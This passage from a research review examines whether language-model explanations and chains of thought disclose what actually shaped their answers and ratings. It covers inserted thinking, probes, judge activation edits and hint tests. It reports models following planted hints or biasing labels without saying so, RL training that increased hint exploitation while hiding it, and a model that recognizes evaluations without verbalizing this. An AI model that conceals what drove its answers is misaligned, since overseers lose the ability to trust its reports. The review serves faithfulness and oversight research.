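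Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted text into the thinking of three reasoning models, where the models would take it for their own. They used open models because the test requires access to the thinking. Each of the 50 requests was for a list of five, such as the greatest scientists of the 20th century, in which the models almost always included a particular item, in this case Einstein. The inserted text was a one-sentence instruction, at the start of the thinking, to leave that item out, and the model continued from there.

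Some inserted reasons were plausible, for example that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name. Others were deliberately extreme, for example that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. The researchers then asked the model why the list didn't mention Einstein. Another model checked whether the reply presented the inserted reason as the first model's own.

| Model | Item listed, nothing inserted | Item listed, extreme reason | Item listed, plausible reason | Disclosed extreme reason | Disclosed plausible reason |
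|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The insertions cut the share of lists with the expected item by 56 to 93 percentage points, so the thinking affects the output. But on average, the models did not disclose the extreme reasons 92% of the time and the plausible ones 60% of the time. They often gave a different reason, such as covering a range of scientific fields.

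DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rates may be too low. The researchers report asking a follow-up question for every reply with an insertion, but about a quarter to nearly half of DeepSeek-R1's lists still contained the item. In those cases, the model couldn't truthfully explain an omission because it hadn't made one.

Where the researchers placed the instruction also mattered. In a case study about Abraham Lincoln, the model reasoned that the user wanted Lincoln excluded when the instruction was in the user's prompt, but wrote "I should avoid Lincoln" when it was in the model's thinking. An explanation pasted into a user's message may therefore have a different effect from one the model wrote.

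The experiment tested lists rather than ratings, and every insertion contained an order as well as a reason. It shows that models follow orders inserted into their thinking, but not how much weight they would give to a reason alone. To test that in Dana's case, one could insert a sentence about the returned wallet without telling the model to score the act leniently.

Researchers can also test dependence without inserting text from elsewhere. When a model explains the same item many times from the same prompt, the runs differ only in the text sampled, so if scores are higher on average after explanations about the theft, the text is the cause. The variance between explanations, about three quarters of the total in Dana's case, therefore measures how much the explanation affects the score. This doesn't work if hidden thinking remains in the context, because the thinking could shape both the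 explanation and the score. It also can't measure the effect of arguments that the model never makes.

### Borrowed reasons that improve ratings

Explanations from another model can also be useful. In *Threading the Needle*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three small judge models reasons taken from the thinking of larger reasoning models. DeepSeek R1 or QwQ-32B first worked through a multiple-choice question. Software then extracted the statements for and against each option, and the judge read them before rating each option's plausibility from 1 to 5.

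With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge and only DeepSeek R1's supporting statements, the typical error against human ratings on social questions fell from 0.86 to 0.77 points. Kendall's tau rose from 0.55 to 0.65 when the judge ranked the options directly. Comments by human raters lowered tau to 0.40, probably because there were few comments and many were vague.

Supporting statements worked better than a mixture of supporting and opposing ones, and opposing statements alone made the results worse. Yet opposing arguments had changed ratings the most in Palta and colleagues' experiment, so a large change in a rating evidently doesn't show that the new rating is closer to what people think.

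The results also don't show that the small judges weighed the reasons. DeepSeek R1's thinking usually makes clear which option it favors, so a judge could improve just by copying the larger model's choice. Giving the judge equally strong reasons for every option would help rule this out.

### Which sentence mattered

A long explanation may contain only one sentence that affects the score. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the importance of each step in solutions to mathematics problems and tested whether language models could identify the important steps by reading.

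They stopped a solution just before a step, had the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. They then did the same from just after the step. The difference between the two rates is the step's "advantage", a term from reinforcement learning. In one geometry solution, two sentences that look equally important had different effects. The model first wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, which didn't change its chance of reaching the original answer. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

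For ratings, the same idea would use the average score:

Advantage of sentence t = E[S | x, e₁ … eₜ] − E[S | x, e₁ … eₜ₋₁]

Here e₁ to eₜ are the sentences of the explanation so far. Before the model explains Dana's act, the expected score is 4.69. If its opening sentence commits it to the explanation about the theft, the expected score rises to 5.2, so that sentence has an advantage of 0.51.

Du and colleagues called a step consequential if it very probably changed the chance of the original answer by more than 10 percentage points. In solutions by Qwen3-1.7B with thinking off, fewer than 2% of steps on the main test problems were consequential. Four language models then rated the importance of each step. The best of them, Qwen3.6-27B, scored a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed.

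Training helped mainly on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, where the trained models scored 0.28 to 0.30 against a ceiling of about 0.6. On correct solutions, they scored at most 0.10 against a ceiling of at least 0.51. Some of the difference between the two groups may arise because wrong solutions often changed course at the final answer, which is an easy place to guess.

The study covers mathematics and used language models as readers, so people reading explanations of moral ratings might do better or worse. But the result is a reason to distrust any untested claim that a particular sentence in an explanation decided the score.

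### When the score is settled in advance

A step can be necessary even if it has no advantage. If a model always works out a sum correctly, writing down an intermediate result doesn't change its chance of success, because it was going to write that result anyway. But removing or altering the result could make the answer wrong.

Du and colleagues also found that with thinking off, 24% of Qwen3-1.7B's solutions had a better than even chance of reaching the correct answer from the first step onward, and with thinking on, 61% did. They describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins. But these chances assume that the model goes on to write out its reasoning, so they don't show that it could have reached the answer without doing so.

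In a test closer to moral ratings, the same small model judged whether people were in the wrong in 100 real-life conflicts. Without a suggested verdict, 58% of its responses contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt suggested that the person was not in the wrong, only 15% did. The model agreed with that suggestion 95% of the time, so the prompt largely determined the verdict and the reasoning rarely changed it.

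Other researchers look for early answers in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the final answer from these numbers. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Theater* that probes could predict the answers of two large reasoning models much earlier than a monitor reading the text could. The gap was largest on easy questions that mostly required recall, while on hard questions the answers depended more on the reasoning. Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident reduced token use by up to 80% on the easy questions and 30% on difficult science questions, with similar accuracy.

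David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, found that after only a few tokens of reasoning, a probe could predict whether the final answer would be correct. Neither study predicts a score on a scale, but the same mechanism could apply. After reading an essay, a model may already represent it as weak, and that first assessment may produce both the critical explanation and the low score.

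There is a limit to how much of the score can be determined before the explanation begins. The model's activations at that point depend only on the prompt, so they are the same in every run and can't determine whether a particular run will give Dana a 3 or a 6. At best, a probe could predict her average of 4.69. The more the score varies between runs, the less of it was determined in advance.

To test this for ratings, a researcher could train a probe on the activations just before the explanation to predict the scores the model will give new essays. If the probe succeeds, the researcher could then swap the explanations. If the scores stay where the probe predicted, the explanations had little influence. If they change to match the new explanations, the early activations predicted the scores only because they predicted which explanation the model would write.

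### Editing activity inside a judge

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so researchers also edit activations and check whether the verdict changes. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) studied 64 open models that evaluate text. They edited the activations of 41 of them by copying in activations from a different run, one layer at a time.

When the judges compared two answers, these edits first reliably flipped the verdict at a median of 58% of the way through the layers. A standard method for reading the verdict from the activations first succeeded at 91%. The edit worked at an earlier layer than the reading in 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements. This comparison is between layers within the processing of a single token, so it doesn't show that a judge's verdict is set before it writes an explanation. The depths are also approximate because the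 researchers tested only ten positions in each model on a few items.

The verdict can also leave out information in the judge's activations. On a test set where the worse answer looks better on the surface, the verdicts of 50 judges agreed with people only 45.6% of the time. A probe trained on the judges' activations agreed 84.6% of the time, or 68.6% after Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and other surface features. They say they haven't shown that the judges use this information to reach their verdicts.

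Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, found something similar when models checked their own answers to mathematics problems. If a person could review only 5% of the answers, choosing them with a probe caught more errors than choosing them by the model's own probability of "yes, this is correct", with a median gain of 7.4 percentage points. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), activations before the verdict predicted which judgments would change when the two answers swapped places. Both results are about prediction, and neither shows what caused the verdict.

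There is less evidence about graded scores. In one example from *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), shifting Gemma-3-12B's activations along a single direction raised its similarity rating for two sentences from 3 to 4. When Mukherjee and Sitaram's judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric, the decision formed only in the last tenth of the layers, and the probes' predictions matched human judgments no better than the judges' own scores did.

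## Testing whether the explanation names what moved the score

An explanation can control a score and still fail to disclose what shaped it. Suppose the prompt about Dana also includes the sentence "A professor of ethics gave this act a 6." Without that sentence, the model explains the theft 70% of the time and the returned wallet 30% of the time, and its average score is 4.69. With it, the model explains the theft 95% of the time. Each explanation still leads to the same scores as before, so the new average is

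0.95 × 5.2 + 0.05 × 3.5 = 5.12

The professor's opinion raised the average by 0.43 points. A researcher who swapped the explanations would still find that the score depends on them. But none of the explanations mentions the professor, so a reader would attribute the whole score to the theft.

An explanation written after the score can't have affected it, but may still correctly state what did. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations*, therefore separate whether an explanation affects an answer from whether it reflects the reasons for that answer, and test only the second.

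### Planting a cue

Researchers usually measure disclosure with a cue test, which adds an irrelevant detail to the prompt:

1. The model answers a question without the cue.
2. The model answers the same question with the cue.
3. If the answer has changed to the one the cue suggests, the researcher checks whether the explanation mentions the cue.

The disclosure rate is the share of these changed answers whose explanations mention the cue.

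Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they reordered the options in the prompt's worked examples so that the correct answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

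In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether two reasoning models mention hints that change their answers. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, such as an expert's opinion or an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that in these tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so length was not a sign of completeness. In a further experiment, a model trained with reinforcement learning learned to exploit hints more often but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

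Cue tests are harder to run on ratings because scores vary by chance, so one changed score is weak evidence that the professor's opinion affected the rating. A researcher would need to run the prompt many times with and without the opinion and compare the average scores. Even then, the opinion changes the explanation in only about a quarter of the runs, and nobody can tell which ones.

### Why disclosure rates differ so much

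Young repeated the hint test with 12 open reasoning models and 498 questions. The hints, which always pointed to a wrong answer, changed the models' answers in 10,276 cases. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

These figures depend heavily on what counts as disclosure. Young also used a second method, which counted any reasoning with certain keywords as disclosure, such as "professor" followed by "believes", and sent the remaining cases to three other models. The table compares the two methods.

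| Hint | Disclosed, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, according to keywords and three models |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

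The models almost always mentioned the professor, but only about half of their reasoning acknowledged relying on the professor's opinion, according to Claude Sonnet 4's assessment. A model can mention an expert in passing and then present its answer as its own analysis.

The wording of the hints matters too. DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgment rate was 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in the one by Chen, Benton and colleagues. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. The higher figure therefore isn't evidence that reasoning models have become more open about using hints.

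Keyword searches found the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only 28.6% of their visible replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 93.0% and zero. Young concludes that the models suppress acknowledgment of the hint. But the prompt asked them to select exactly one answer, and a short reply giving only that answer would leave out every reason, including the hint. Whatever the cause, a user who sees only the reply learns much less than one who can read the thinking.

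Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave 15 open models information about a user's preferences, such as a political leaning, and counted disclosure only when the reasoning included a decision to fit the answer to that preference. The information was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference. It came either in the user's message or through a tool, such as a search of the user's files.

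All 15 models disclosed the preference less often when they had to infer it and when it came through a tool. The drop from the user's message to the tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. A standard cue test puts a plain hint in the user's message, so it may overstate how often a judge discloses such influences when it also reads old emails or a student's file.

In some of the undisclosed cases, the user's preference may not have influenced the answer. Each side of an issue was the user's preference equally often, so a model that ignored the preference could still match it up to half the time. The models' answers matched it in 43% to 58% of cases, depending on how they received the information. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by including only questions on which the model had not taken a side when the cue was absent.

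### What the laboratories report

Cue tests can stop working when models improve. If a model ignores every planted hint, there are no changed answers to check, although other details may still affect it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the vanishing signal problem. It quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes how the company tested the model, as stating that the company had no viable dedicated evaluations for the faithfulness of reasoning.

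In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model recognizes it is being tested and reasons about being graded at significant rates, and doesn't always put this into words. This complicates cue tests because a planted hint may reveal that the question is a test. Gema and colleagues excluded replies whose reasoning showed such awareness (2.7% of replies when the cue was in the user's message), but this filter misses any awareness that a model doesn't write down.

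### Dates and authors in a judge's explanation

LLM judges have the same problem. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, had six models choose the better of two texts and briefly justify the choice. They labeled one text as old (1950) and the other as new (2025), then switched the labels. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative writing pieces.

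The table gives results for five of the judges. "Shift" is how much more often, in percentage points, a judge chose a text when it had the newer date. "Mentioned" is the share of all justifications that referred to the date.

| Judge | Factual answers: shift | Factual answers: mentioned | Creative writing: shift | Creative writing: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
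| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, had a shift of 71 points on creative writing and never mentioned the date. Labels identifying the author as a person or a language model had smaller effects, and the judges mentioned them at most 2% of the time.

A date has some relevance to a factual answer, since an explanation from 1950 may be out of date. This could be why Gemma and Qwen mentioned the date so often for factual answers and almost never for creative writing. The format also encouraged omissions, because the judges gave their choice first and then a concise reason, which had little room for more than one point.

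Gemma and Qwen also show that a cue can affect a judge's score even when the judge mentions it. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested this with anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number in a question to pull an estimate toward it. When seven models had to restate every number in the prompt before answering, the pull weakened only slightly on all five test questions, and the result was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Making a judge write down the professor's 6 before it rates Dana may therefore do little to reduce the 6's influence on the score.

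### True, flipped and placebo labels

Another approach is to design the procedure so that cues have less influence. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested one such design in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, using small open versions of Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Zephyr with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models compared 1,000 pairs of summaries and could choose either summary or call a tie. In most of the experiments, both summaries were paraphrases by the same language model, so there was little real difference between them. Two people each checked 100 pairs and judged 94 and 92 of them to be ties.

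The judges saw the pairs under five conditions:

- Blind: no labels.
- True: a label on the first summary names a language model as its author, and a label on the second names an older program that copies sentences from the document.
- Flipped: the same labels, switched.
- Placebo: a credible-looking badge that carries no information.
- Reveal-after: flipped labels, followed by the true ones and a new verdict.

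The names of these conditions can mislead, because when one language model has written both summaries, one of the two "true" labels is false.

Tapwal and colleagues compared three prompts. The baseline asked for a verdict and a short explanation. The criterion-guided prompt also listed accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The third, Proof-Before-Preference, used an evidence lock:

1. The judge writes notes on each criterion and cites the passages that support them, without giving a verdict.
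2. Using only those notes, it scores each summary from 0 to 5 on every criterion.
3. It combines the scores into a ranking and justifies the ranking from the notes.

This resembles two-step elicitation, with the added rules that the explanation must cite evidence and the scoring step must not add any. The rule against adding evidence is only an instruction, and the published prompt still includes the labels, which could influence which passages the judge chooses.

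The table shows how often verdicts changed in the reveal-after condition and how often the judges called a tie when they used the lock without labels.

| Judge | Changed, baseline | Changed, criterion-guided | Changed, evidence lock | Ties with the lock, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 85% | 80% | 22% | 93.7% |
| Llama | 78% | 80% | 5% | 92.4% |
| Mistral | 76% | 76% | 8% | 82.4% |
| Qwen | 83% | 82% | 18% | 88.5% |
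| Zephyr | 82% | 80% | 15% | 89.7% |

Tapwal and colleagues interpret the baseline changes as judges following the labels, but their other results don't fit this. With the baseline prompt, Mistral and Zephyr chose the first summary in all 1,000 pairs, whether the labels were true or flipped. Correcting the flipped labels should therefore have changed nothing, but Mistral changed 76% of its verdicts and Zephyr changed 82%. The correction may have implied that the first verdict was wrong, a problem that also affects self-correction. A useful control would be to tell the judge that the original labels were right and ask again.

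The labels clearly changed the judges' choices. The baseline judges chose the first summary in 46% to 55% of pairs without labels and in 75% to 100% with true labels. With the labels switched, all five still chose the first summary in at least 75% of pairs, although a judge that prefers summaries by language models should have switched to the second. A simple preference for the first position should also have averaged out, because the researchers describe randomizing the order. The cause of the shift is therefore unclear.

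Ties explain part of the lock's advantage. They are usually the right answer for these pairs, but a judge that calls nearly everything a tie will rarely change its verdict. Ties can't be the whole explanation, because the criterion-guided judges also called 71% to 84% of pairs ties without labels, and that share fell to between 8% and 22% with true labels. With the lock, it stayed between 82% and 93%. The lock seems to have made the judges less sensitive to labels. A test on pairs with a known better summary could show whether it also makes them less sensitive to quality.

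The study measures the influence of labels more directly than it measures whether judges disclose that influence. The researchers checked whether the wording of each explanation leaned toward the label's description, not whether the explanation cited the label as an influence. On this measure, which runs from 0 to 1, Mistral's explanations scored about 0.43 and Llama's 0.25 to 0.35 when the labels were flipped but the verdict was the same as without labels. The other three scored 0.10 or less.

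### Padding one of the summaries

Tapwal and colleagues also added redundant text to one summary in each pair. With the criterion-guided prompt, 90% to 97% of the resulting movement in verdicts was toward the longer summary, compared with 35% to 70% for the baseline and at most 18% with the lock.

These percentages are shares of the verdicts that moved, so they don't show how many moved. If padding moves 2% of verdicts, all toward the longer summary, the figure is 100%. If it moves 10% toward the longer summary and another 10% into ties, the figure is only 50%, although the padding had a much larger effect. In absolute terms, the longer summary gained 9 to 14 percentage points with the criterion-guided prompt, 4 to 11 with the baseline and at most 2 with the lock. The criterion-guided judges were still the most affected, but by a much smaller margin than in the first set of figures.

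The criterion-guided judges could also gain more from padding. They started with mostly ties, so padding could add up to about 80 to 90 points. The baseline judges never called a tie and already chose each summary about half the time, so padding could add at most about 50 points. The paper gives no confidence intervals or repeated runs. A difference of a few points could be due to the choice of pairs, but one as large as 76% against 8% can't be.

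The paper describes the criterion-guided judge as reasoning through the criteria before deciding. But the published template puts the verdict before the explanation and, apart from the list of criteria, is nearly identical to the baseline. If the judges used that template, the verdicts changed because the instructions named the criteria, and the result can't show whether reasoning before a verdict makes a judge easier to sway. "Completeness" might encourage a judge to reward extra text, though "conciseness" should do the reverse.

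### Mentioning what matters more than what doesn't

A model could reach a 100% disclosure rate by repeating the whole prompt, so a high rate alone doesn't show that an explanation is informative. Siegel and colleagues therefore compare how often explanations mention details that changed the answer with how often they mention details that didn't.

Researchers inserted random adjectives and adverbs into questions. In one question, Qwen2.5-72B had to decide whether a text about a teacher telling students to be quiet in a museum supports the claim that she wants them to enjoy the trip. Adding "exultantly" before "enjoy" changed the model's answer from neutral to contradiction, and its explanation used the word. In another, describing a building as "greyish" changed the model's answer on whether a man sweeping the ground was outdoors, but its explanation didn't mention the color, and no human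 reader would have guessed that it mattered.

For each insertion, let I be 1 if the answer changed and 0 if it didn't, and let E be 1 if the explanation mentioned the new word and 0 if it didn't. The correlation between I and E is zero if a model mentions the new word equally often whether or not the answer changed. This measure also has a weakness, as this invented example with 1,000 insertions shows.

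| Explanations | Mentioned, of 50 words that changed the answer | Mentioned, of 950 words that didn't | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 30 (60%) | 95 (10%) | 0.33 |
| Long | 45 (90%) | 380 (40%) | 0.22 |

Short and long explanations both mention the influential words 50 percentage points more often than the others, and the long ones miss far fewer of them. But the correlation favors the short ones, because most inserted words have no effect and each mention of such a word lowers the correlation. Siegel and colleagues found the same pattern in real explanations. To address it, they requested explanations of several lengths and combined the results into a version of AUC, where 0.5 means that the mentions carry no information about which words were influential.

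Among 75 models, the larger and more accurate ones did better on every measure. But the tests used everyday language tasks, where a model's judgment rarely rests on a reason people would disapprove of. The researchers warn that the results may overstate how well models do when it does, such as when someone's race influences the judgment.

The same test could work for ratings. Instead of recording whether the answer changed, a researcher would measure how far the score distribution moved, using a quantity called total variation distance:

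½ × Σₛ |P(s | x′) − P(s | x)|

Here x is the original prompt and x′ is the edited one. Adding the professor's opinion to Dana's case moves the distribution by 0.25, so a quarter of the probability shifts to other scores. Good explanations would mention the professor more often than they would mention an added word that moves the distribution by 0.01.

### Incomplete explanations that help people predict

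Critics of cue tests reply that an explanation can be useful without being complete. Even Barez and colleagues, who argue that a chain of thought alone is not an adequate explanation, accept that it needn't include every internal computation. They also cite a warning by Zaman and Srivastava that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, though they consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous. In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a memorized table of approximate sums, but when asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. That description is wrong about the mechanism, but anyone who believed it would correctly predict the model's answers to similar sums.

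Mayne and colleagues tested whether explanations help with prediction. A model answered a question and explained its answer, and five other models then predicted its answer to a slightly different question, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

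An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. The 18 models tested, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, had gains of 11% to 37% across 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics.

An explanation could help just by supplying general facts about the topic. To check this, the researchers replaced the model's explanations with ones from another model that had given the same answers. The model's own explanations helped more, even when the other model was stronger. This is good evidence that explanations contain some information about how that particular model decides.

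In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), Hong and Roth found that explanations helped people, as well as LLM judges, predict more accurately how a model would answer altered yes-or-no questions. Explanations written after the answer worked about as well as a chain of thought written before it, so an explanation evidently doesn't have to influence an answer to be informative about it. Explanations written afterward raised the stronger LLM judge's accuracy by an average of 15.6 points, compared with 14.9 for chains of thought.

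Most of the prediction errors remained, though, and some explanations made things worse. Mayne and colleagues found that 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Each model answered each version only once, so chance could have caused either reversal, but readers could not have told from the stated principle that gender might matter.

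Planted cues don't cover all the influences a researcher might miss. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) look for unexpected behavior in responses to ordinary requests, then edit the prompt to find its cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. In reasoning models, they found many behaviors whose causes were hard to predict even from the visible chain of thought. They also cite a training method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 points in hint tests but only 2 on more general questions, so success with planted hints may not carry over to other influences.

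A researcher could also use repeated edits in Dana's case, collecting 30 scores with the professor's opinion, 30 without it and 30 with the professor's 6 changed to a 2. If the average score followed the professor's number, the opinion would be a cause of the score even if no explanation mentioned it.
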